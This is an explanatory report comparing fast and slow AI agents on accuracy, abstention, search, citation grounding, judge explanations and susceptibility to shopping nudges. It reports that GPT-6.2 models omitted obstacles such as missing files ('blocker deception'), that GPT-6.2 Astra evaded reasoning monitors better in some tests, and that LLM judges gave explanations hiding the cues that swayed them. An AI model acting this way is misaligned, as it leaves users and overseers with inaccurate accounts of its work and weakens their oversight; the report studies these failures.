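If reasoning corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers (g) and spoils 5% of its right ones (b), a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points and loses 2.5, a net gain of 12.5. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls by 1.5. The rates are the same in both cases, but the second model starts with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

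This is one explanation for why the same setting can help greatly with mathematics and slightly harm an easier task. An average gain can therefore mislead an operator whose agent mostly handles easy questions, because reasoning may lower the agent's accuracy on that work even though it raises its score on a difficult benchmark.

Too little reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as it did for DiffusionGemma under a 128-token limit. Researchers who compare reasoning turned off with only one short limit could therefore conclude that reasoning hurts when a longer limit would have helped. To find the point at which extra reasoning stops helping, they need to test several limits on the same questions.

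The best length of reasoning also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both models as producing better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. This is a difference between models, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if either one reasoned for longer. But it does mean token count is a poor measure of how well an agent has thought about a problem.

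### Whether reasoning helps an agent admit that it doesn't know

An agent abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks enough information. Whether it should do so depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. An agent that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × c points from answering, which is positive only when

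p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses 3, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for errors, it should always guess. A benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers therefore rewards guessing, and a model trained to do well on it may learn not to abstain.

The evidence on how reasoning affects confidence is mixed. Ziabari and colleagues found that their slow models expressed more uncertainty, while their fast models gave more definitive answers. Much of this difference may come from the training examples, in which the deliberate answers were full of qualifications. By contrast, in tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on was 97.4% confident on average but right only 75.6% of the time.

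Those two figures show that confidence could have been of only limited use for deciding when to abstain. Confidence averaged 2.6 points below complete certainty, so at most 2.6 / 25, or about 10%, of the answers could have had a confidence of 75% or less. But 24.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if every low-confidence answer was wrong, abstaining at 75% or below would still have left wrong answers to at least 14% of all questions.

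The problem is in one model's probabilities, and another reasoning model might do better. Neither experiment measured how often models decline to answer when allowed to. Still, the finding shows that careful-sounding reasoning or higher accuracy is not enough to make an agent abstain at the right times. An operator can raise the confidence threshold for answering or calibrate the probabilities on questions with known answers, but should check the result separately with reasoning on and off.

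### What searching adds

For a short factual question, the value of search depends on how likely the model was to know the answer already.

Let s be the probability that the search puts a page with the correct answer in the model's input. Let u be the probability that the model then answers correctly, and m the probability that it answers correctly when the search has missed. Its accuracy with search is

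s × u + (1 − s) × m

For an obscure question, a model might be right 40% of the time from memory. If s = 0.80, u = 0.95 and m = 0.30, search raises its accuracy to 82%. For a famous fact, the model might be right 98% of the time from memory. Even a better search (s = 0.95, u = 0.98 and m = 0.80) would then lower its accuracy slightly, to about 97%. This happens because m can be lower than the accuracy from memory, since irrelevant or mistaken pages may lead the model to abandon an answer it knew.

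The formula also separates two faults that need different fixes. If s is low, the agent needs better queries or a better search engine. If u is low, the search finds the right page but the model misreads it or relies on something else, and more searching may do little to help.

Accuracy alone doesn't fully show how search affects an agent, because search can change both how many questions it answers wrongly and how many it declines to answer. The invented results below, for 100 questions, illustrate this.

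| Agent | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| No search, abstains when unsure | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% |
| Search, abstains when unsure | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89% |

The searching agent made 40 fewer errors than the agent that always answers, but only 5 fewer than the one that abstains when unsure. Most of the apparent reduction in errors therefore came from being willing to say "I don't know", which doesn't require search. Search mainly allowed the agent to correctly answer questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.

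A fair experiment would therefore keep the model, the reasoning effort and the instructions about abstaining the same, and vary only whether the agent can search. It would also have to block pages that reproduce the test with its answers, so the agent couldn't look them up. The experiments on reasoning involved no search, and Epoch's tests gave every model a workspace and tools, so neither can show how much searching adds.

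An agent can also misinterpret a failed search. If it finds nothing about a recall of a particular car, there may have been no recall, or the query may have used the wrong model name. An agent that turns "I found no recall" into "there was no recall" claims more than its evidence supports.

### Whether a long task comes out the same way twice

A slow agent can take a different path each time it attempts a task. One different query brings up a different page, which leads to different notes and perhaps a different conclusion. Klement describes noise in about 9% to 11% of recommendations, each a single decision on fixed text. If a task contained ten decisions, and each independently had a 10% chance of differing between two runs, the runs would match on all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

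Most users don't need agents to match at every step, since two agents can read different pages and reach the same correct answer. For most purposes, the better measure is how often an agent succeeds when it repeats the whole task. An agent with an average success rate of 50% might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the others, or it might have an even chance on every task. Running each task once can't distinguish these cases, but over three runs of each task, the first agent would succeed every time on 50% of tasks and the second on only 12.5%.

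Games provide some data on long tasks with a clear result. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which models played the strategy game Slay the Spire by operating a computer for long stretches without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where strong human players win an estimated 85%. In the game's 2026 sequel, about which the models have less information, Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest level, which is easier than the original's.

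If the runs are independent, a 98% success rate gives an 82% chance of ten wins in a row. With a 17% success rate, the chance of winning twice in a row is about 3%, but the chance of at least one win in ten attempts is 84%. Some of the variation comes from the game, which changes the cards and maps between runs, so these figures don't isolate the agent's own inconsistency. They do show how much a task's difficulty can affect whether the same agent seems dependable.

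Running an agent many times helps only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. In a game, the rules determine whether an attempt won, but there is no such signal to show which of ten conflicting research reports is right. Agreement among reports can also be misleading if they all rest on the same early mistake.

### First attempts and missed findings

Epoch's tests more closely resemble the work people give to slow agents. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

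Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. According to Hong and colleagues, 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. A report that meets 65% of its requirements may still be unusable if it lacks a conclusion. The leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

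The average also excludes a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. But when the same model had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's employee standard on any task. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

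In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt is surprising in a slow agent, since the loop lets it revise. But an agent can reason for a long time about how to carry out a plan without considering whether a different plan would be better. An agent that misses the key finding may have done the analysis correctly but emphasized something less important.

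Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking an agent to review its draft, or to choose the best of ten, may not fix the flaws. A reviewer with a separate list of requirements is more likely to notice what the draft lacks. Epoch did not compare agents with and without reasoning, so these results show how well leading agents do the work, and reasoning may still have improved it.

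### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can also find a problem and fail to mention it. Suppose a user asks for total sales across three regional files, and the agent finds that one file is missing. It adds up the other two correctly and returns the total without mentioning the missing file, so the user has no reason to suspect that a region is absent.

OpenAI tested for this in its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

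The comparison is between models, so it is no evidence that reasoning causes the omissions. It does show that an agent can get better at one part of a job and worse at reporting what it did. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so part of the problem is what the agent has been told to report.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reliably reveal a missing obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a finding from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz also doubts that similar alignment scores mean similar safety, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

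The harness can check for simple obstacles more dependably. When a file fails to open, ordinary code can record the failure and attach it to the final report, whether or not the model mentions it. This would catch the missing sales file but not GPT-6 Astra's badly chosen token budget, because in that case the software did exactly what the agent asked.

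## Which agents tie their claims to checkable evidence

Users rarely see everything an agent did before it answered. A citation lets them check part of the answer, as long as the source exists, opens and supports the claim. A fast agent has read no pages it could cite. A slow agent may have read dozens, but slow agents still invent links and cite pages that don't support what they wrote.

### Four levels of grounding

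Suppose an agent writes that daily vitamin C does not reduce the number of colds most people catch. The grounding of that claim can reach any of four levels:

1. The answer names a source, such as an article with authors and a year.
2. The source exists and the reader can open it.
3. The source supports the claim as the agent worded it.
4. The source is a good one for this claim.

Each level takes more work to check than the one before. Software can quickly test whether a link opens, but someone has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim. Judging the quality of the source may take knowledge of the field. For example, a supplement seller's blog might support a claim word for word but still be weak evidence for it.

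*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its checker to count a source as partial support if it backs only part of a claim. For example, a trial in marathon runners would partly support a claim about athletes and office workers. The checker also judges separately whether the claim is true, and may use other evidence to do so. The two verdicts can differ because an agent can attach the wrong link to a true claim or accurately report a page that is mistaken.

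### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarize how well the citations in an answer support its claims:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with at least one supporting citation / all claims

A hypothetical report makes ten claims. Four have one supporting citation each, two have one citation each that does not support them, and four have no citation. Its precision is 4/6, or 67%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%. The table compares this report with two altered versions.

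| Version of the report | Citations | Supporting citations | Claims with support | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% | 40% |
| Without the two bad citations | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| With five links on every claim | 50 | 10 | 8 | 20% | 80% |

Every link in the second version is sound, but the reader cannot check six of the ten claims. In the third version, the reader can find support for eight claims, but only after opening many useless pages. An agent can therefore do well in an audit that reports only precision by citing little, or in one that reports only recall by citing everything. Neither measure accounts for the importance of each claim, so a report can score well on both even if its most important claim is unsupported.

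### How each kind of agent produces a citation

A fast agent without retrieval writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. References have a regular form, so the model can produce a plausible title, journal and list of authors for a paper that does not exist. It is more likely to cite a famous paper correctly, because the details appear many times in its training text.

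A decision model returns only probabilities, so it cannot cite anything. It could check other agents' citations, since a developer can give it a claim and a passage and ask whether the passage supports the claim, but it would not give reasons for its answer.

A slow agent that searches can quote what it has read, but its citations can go wrong in more ways. It may misread the page, or write a claim from memory and then cite a page on the same topic that doesn't contain the claim. It may also take a fact from one page and cite another, an easy mistake when it works from notes and no longer has the pages in its input.

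The risk grows when some agents read pages and an orchestrator writes the report from their summaries. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces errors by checking each agent's output against its input. In the two systems with stronger models, most failures were citation errors by the orchestrator. The system with a smaller model made things up at every stage. Fixes aimed at these faults raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7.

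### References from memory

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models invent references when they cannot search. They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself invented, so the models had to name another suitable paper or decline. The researchers searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models supplied.

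Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper, 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined. Even when the paper was real and its identifier worked, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the models typically kept the correct first author and invented the others.

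Newer models did better, but the five released in 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references and got every field right in only 31.8% of responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, at 10.2% of all requests, because it declined 52.1% of them. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were invented, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered.

These results compare models without retrieval. Some of the 26 were reasoning models, but Topaz and colleagues did not vary reasoning within a model. They also asked the models for references, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that studies of this kind can't show how often models volunteer them.

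Models still make citation errors when they search. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested models that could search on writing bibliographic entries for scientific papers. When they searched, they got 84.2% of the fields right. For recent papers, they searched in more than 97% of cases, but their accuracy was only 65%. GPT-5 consulted a median of about 65 sources per recent or little-cited paper, so these errors did not come from a lack of searching.

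Invented references also appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Such estimates depend on the software used to detect invented references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The new version corrects that figure and says that errors in extracting text from PDF files can make real references look invented.

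### Quick search compared with deep research

Several companies offer both a quick search mode and a deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a report with citations. Comparing the two shows how citations change when an agent searches and reasons for longer, though the differences may also reflect a different model or different instructions. Because both modes search, the comparison is not a strict test of fast agents against slow ones.

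In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave deep research products 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model paired each statement in the reports with its link, read the linked page and decided whether the page supported the statement. Citation precision, which Du and colleagues call citation accuracy, is the share of statements judged to be supported. They also counted the supported citations in each report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still used both measures in October 2026.

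*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the links in answers to the same 100 tasks worked. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. This method would also count a dead link as invented if it had pointed to a real page that the archive never saved.

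| Product | Citation precision | Supported citations per report | Share of links invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 81.8% | 32.9 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 88.4% | 4.8 | 8.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 3.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 74.4% | 8.7 | Not tested |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | 48.7% | 11.3 | Not tested |
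| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.7% | 14.7 | Not tested |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 | Not tested |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | Not tested |

Deep research reports from all three companies contained many more supported citations than quick answers did, but the effect on precision, the share of citations that were supported, varied. Gemini's precision stayed the same, so its unsupported citations increased in proportion to its supported ones. At these rates, a quick Gemini answer contains about 7 unsupported citations and a deep research report about 25. Gemini's deep research reports also had about 15 invented links each, while its quick answers averaged less than one.

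OpenAI's deep research agent had lower precision than GPT-4o with search but invented a smaller share of its links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may allow only links to pages the agent actually visited, though they could not confirm this. They report that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight quick search models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, so the combined figure is misleading as a guide to deep research agents in general.

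The Perplexity results come closest to separating the effect of reasoning from that of search, because all five products search. The two with "Reasoning" in their names had much lower precision than their plain counterparts. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the underlying models may differ in other ways, but the results give no reason to expect reasoning alone to make citations more accurate.

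In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit from deep research in GPT-5. They collected answers to 303 questions in August 2025, split each answer into statements, and had a language model check every statement against every source listed. This let them measure whether any listed source supported a statement, even if it wasn't cited for that statement.

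| Measure | GPT-5 with web search | GPT-5 deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per answer | 34.9 | 141.6 |
| Citation precision | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Supporting statement–source pairs that the answer cites | 17.9% | 87.5% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 58.9% | 12.5% |
| Listed sources that the answer never cites | 51.7% | 0% |

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the language model's judgments about support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. The value 87.5% also appears for three different measures of GPT-5's deep research mode, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

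Other deep research agents did far worse. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports were not supported by any listed source. Du and colleagues had measured a precision of 90.2% for the same product. High precision can go with low recall, but this explains only part of the gap, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured a lower precision of 58.0%. The two studies used different questions, dates and checking models. A buyer therefore can't judge how reliable a product's citations are from the label "deep research".

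All these comparisons used products from 2025. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, still describes deep research systems as performing poorly on citation recall. Rao and colleagues tested three somewhat newer quick search models on 2,177 questions from 32 fields and found that 4.2% to 9.4% of each model's links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

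### Citations in answers about the news

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers overall, including 72% of Gemini's, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

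Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all linked to pages that did not exist. ChatGPT gave detailed figures on Chinese exports that were mostly missing from the two sources it cited, and Gemini cited an eBay listing when answering on the same subject. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claims.

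The study's instructions may have made some of this worse. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's content where possible, and Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or giving no link. The study did not compare quick and deep modes.

By February 2026, chatbots with search were answering many factual questions about the news correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports, usually less than a day old. Four scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. Scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the chatbots answered without a list of options.

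Switching off search in this experiment lowered accuracy from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could infer a good deal from the questions and options alone. Retrieving the wrong source or nothing relevant caused more than 70% of errors. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer.

A correct answer can still have a bad citation, so these scores don't show that the sourcing problems of 2025 have gone away. The Hindi results suggest that some remain. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English pages existed and covered the same events, but gave different details from the Hindi reports on which the questions were based.

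### Good sources and a fair sample of them

Answers with better sources are not always more accurate. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scores source quality and factual accuracy separately in answers about politics and current events. The source score depends on the type of source, such as an official record, a scholarly work or a commercial page, and on whether a state controls the outlet. *NewsBench* also scores neutrality, and each of the four leading models tested had a different pattern of weaknesses across the three measures.

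The source score excludes answers that cite nothing, so an assistant doesn't lose points for omitting sources altogether. Wilde and colleagues also count a claim as false only when evidence clearly contradicts it. A claim that nobody can confirm would therefore count as factual.

An agent can also grade sources before it uses them. Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, built a checker of health claims that gives each relevant article a weight w from 0 to 6. The article earns one point for each of six features of a scientific paper, such as an experimental setup, statistical significance and limitations. A language model also records a verdict v, which is 1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it. The agreement score is

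σ = Σ(w × v) / Σw

Suppose the claim is that vitamin C prevents colds. Two trials with weights of 6 and 5 refute it, and a seller's page with a weight of 1 supports it. The score is (−6 − 5 + 1) / 12 = −0.83, which is strong enough for the system to reject the claim at once. With equal weights, the score would be only −0.33. But the weights depend on an article's form, so a badly run trial with all six features would still get the full weight of 6. The experiments did not test how much the weighting improved accuracy.

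A report can cite good sources accurately and still mislead if the search found a one-sided selection. For example, of 20 sound studies of a treatment, 8 might find a benefit and 12 find none. An agent might read six, five of which find a benefit, and describe each one correctly. Its citation precision and recall would both be 100%, but a reader would conclude that most of the evidence favors the treatment.

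*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect when an agent's search has skewed the evidence it gathers. The method predicts which side each available document supports, then corrects the average of those predictions using the recorded probabilities that the agent would select each document and reach each round of searching. An auditor needs the agent's logs to apply it. A reader with only the finished report could search separately for opposing evidence, but cannot tell from the citations what the agent passed over.

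### Why a written explanation is not evidence

An agent may give a rationale, its own explanation of why its answer is right, instead of a source. Evidence is something a reader can examine independently of the agent. In mathematics a rationale can also serve as evidence, because the reader can verify each step whether or not the model relied on it. A reader can't do this with a judge's explanation of why one story is better than another.

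*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the explanations of LLM judges reveal what influenced their verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a sentence about each text that assigned it an irrelevant label, either a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (expert, human, language model or unknown). They then swapped the labels within each pair and kept everything else the same.

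They used two measures:

- The verdict shift rate is how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has the favored label than when the labels are the other way round.
- The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason for the verdict.

GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. The table gives the shifts for all the labels.

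| Labels (favored label first) | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The judges never mentioned the labels in any condition, so the cue acknowledgment rate was zero throughout. They explained their verdicts by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

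A rate of zero is a problem here because the labels changed many of the verdicts. A judge that ignored the labels would have no reason to mention them. The smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance, since there were only 100 pairs. The larger ones may understate how many verdicts changed, because Marioriyad and colleagues define the measure as the share of verdicts that flip but calculate it as a difference between two rates. If 40 verdicts moved toward the favored label and 10 moved away from it, the measure would be 30, although 50 verdicts had changed.

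The requested format put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have shaped the verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reasoning written before a verdict would reveal more. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models often followed a hint in the prompt but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. Their own experiment involved no search, but a judge with access to sources could have the same fault if it chose its answer first and looked for support afterwards.

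### What a reader can check

| Output | What the reader can check | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from a decision model | How often the model was right on similar questions with known answers | Why it favored this answer |
| Quick answer without search | Whether any source it names exists and supports the claim | Where the model learned the claim |
| Reasoning without search | Whether each step follows from the one before | Whether those steps led to the answer |
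| Quick answer with search | Whether the links open and support the claims | Which pages the search missed |
| Deep research report | The same, for many more links | Why the agent read some pages and passed over others |

Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Software can do the simplest check, which is whether a link works. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. The models also had to act on the results, and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

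Checking whether a page supports a claim still requires reading it, and few readers will open every link in a report with more than a hundred. They can check a random sample instead. If 20% of the citations are unsupported, a reader who opens five at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵), and opening ten raises the chance to 89%. Someone about to act on the report is better off starting with the claims the decision depends on, because a random sample could easily miss them.

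## Popularity labels and preselected options in online choices

When an agent shops for someone, that person may never see the page where the agent made its choice. Shops design these pages to influence buyers. Two of the most common ways they do this are setting a default, which is an option selected in advance, and adding a popularity label such as "best seller".

Halimeh and colleagues, at Paderborn University, borrow a distinction between automatic and reflective nudges from the nudging researchers Hansen and Jespersen. An automatic nudge, such as a default, works without any reflection, since a buyer who does nothing ends up with the default. A popularity label is a reflective nudge because the buyer has to read it and take it into account. If the distinction carries over to software, reasoning should make an agent less likely to keep a default and more likely to follow a label. Halimeh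 and colleagues designed their shopping experiment to test this prediction.

### 3,600 agents in a grocery store

The experiment adapts a 2021 study of human shoppers. A user who still needed a few products for a meal with friends asked each agent to choose whichever product it preferred in each of six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. Each category offered two products side by side, each with a picture and a brief description. The agent operated the store through a browser and could change its selections on a summary page before confirming them.

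Each agent saw one of three versions of the store. The plain version marked neither product in a category. The default version preselected one product in every category, and the label version gave one product in every category a note that customers were most satisfied with it. For each version, Halimeh and colleagues ran each of their six models 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning set to high.

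The two products in a pair may not be equally attractive. Suppose 80% of agents prefer organic milk to ordinary milk in the plain store. If the label were always on the organic milk, 80% of agents would choose the labeled product even if they ignored the label. Halimeh and colleagues therefore marked one product of each pair for half of the agents and the other product for the other half. If the label has no effect, the expected share of agents that choose the marked milk is

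0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

If a cue had no effect, agents would choose the target product 50% of the time whatever their original preference, so a share well above 50% shows that the cue influenced their choices. In the plain store, the researchers designated one product of each pair as the target without marking it, and agents chose it about half the time. The table gives the estimates for all six models together.

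| Version of the store | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 50% | About 50% |
| One product preselected | 92% | 86% |
| One product labeled | 96% | 98% |

The results match the prediction, but reasoning had a much smaller effect than the cues. With reasoning on, agents still kept the default far more often than chance. Halimeh and colleagues also report that agents responded more strongly to both cues than people did in the original study. The differences between the columns concern reasoning, not search.

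### Why two points near the ceiling can matter

A rise from 96% to 98% in choices that follow the label is small in percentage points compared with a fall from 92% to 86%, but it halves the share of choices that go against the label, from 4% to 2%. A rise from 50% to 52% would reduce that share by only a twenty-fifth.

In rounded figures, reasoning raised the share of choices that followed the label from 96% to 98%. This doubles the odds of following it, from 24:1 to 49:1, where odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Halimeh and colleagues estimate that the odds rose by a factor of 1.71, with a 95% interval from 1.26 to 2.20. In their unrounded results, the share of choices that resisted the label fell from 3.6% without reasoning to 2.1% with it, a drop of about two fifths. For the default, reasoning nearly doubled the share that resisted,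 from 7.9% to 14.4%.

The two effects of reasoning are similar in size on the odds scale, but they change different numbers of purchases. In 100 choices, reasoning would lead to six or seven fewer acceptances of a default and one or two more acceptances of a labeled product.

### Large and small models

The models differ a lot, which the averages don't show. The table gives the estimated share of choices that followed the cue, first with reasoning off and then with reasoning high, for a large model and a smaller, faster one from each provider.

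| Model | Size | Default, off → high | Label, off → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Large | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Large | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Small | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Small | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | 100% → 99% | 97% → almost 100% |

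Reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mostly in the large models. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for almost two thirds of the total drop across the six models, and with reasoning on, it chose the preselected product no more often than chance. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the popularity label mainly in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and slightly weakened it in GPT-5.4. The large models already followed the label so often without reasoning that the rate could hardly rise.

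Averaged over both reasoning settings, defaults had a stronger effect on the small models and labels on the large ones. Halimeh and colleagues treat these patterns as tentative because they had not predicted any difference by size and had only three models in each size group.

The Claude models may also have changed little because they kept working step by step with the reasoning setting off. Halimeh and colleagues had checked the setting by asking all six models to count letters in words such as "waspbewwy". GPT-5.4-mini was right 33% of the time with reasoning off and 96% with it on. Both Claude models were right every time at both settings, and with reasoning off they usually spelled the words out in their visible answers. A Claude agent with reasoning off may therefore not strictly be a fast agent, and its results are weak evidence about whether reasoning matters.

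### Decision models in the same store

A decision model is a purer example of a fast agent because it writes nothing. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the grocery experiment to three decision models: Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1. As in the complete tasks of System1-Arena, the harness carried out the available action to which the model assigned the highest probability. Each model completed 200 runs in each version of the store, for a total of 10,800 choices.

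| Model | Chose the preselected product | Chose the labeled product |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |

In the plain store, the three models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. A run took 5.8 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent on average. Kaltenpoth and colleagues report that this was 8 to 19 times faster and 60 to 280 times cheaper than a language-model agent.

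They report the combined results as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The plain store has log-odds of −0.09. The default adds 5.52 to this number and the label adds 1.99. A total of x converts to a probability by the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

| Version of the store | Log-odds (x) | Probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.09 | 48% |
| One product preselected | −0.09 + 5.52 = 5.43 | 99.6% |
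| One product labeled | −0.09 + 1.99 = 1.90 | 87% |

The simple averages of the three models' shares are a little lower than the combined figures, at 98.9% for the default and 84% for the label, because Kaltenpoth and colleagues averaged the effects as log-odds. On that scale, the distance from 96% to 98% is greater than that from 82% to 84%, so a model close to 100%, such as d1, raises the combined figure more.

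The size of the default effect is uncertain for the same reason. Jev went against the default in roughly one of its 1,200 choices. One more or one fewer such choice would greatly change the estimated odds but make no practical difference to a shopper.

### Does a label work only when an agent weighs it?

Halimeh and colleagues' explanation is that a preselected option succeeds when the agent doesn't weigh the alternatives, so reasoning gives the agent a chance to compare the products and choose a different one. They argue that reasoning can strengthen the effect of a popularity label because the label works when the agent reads and weighs it.

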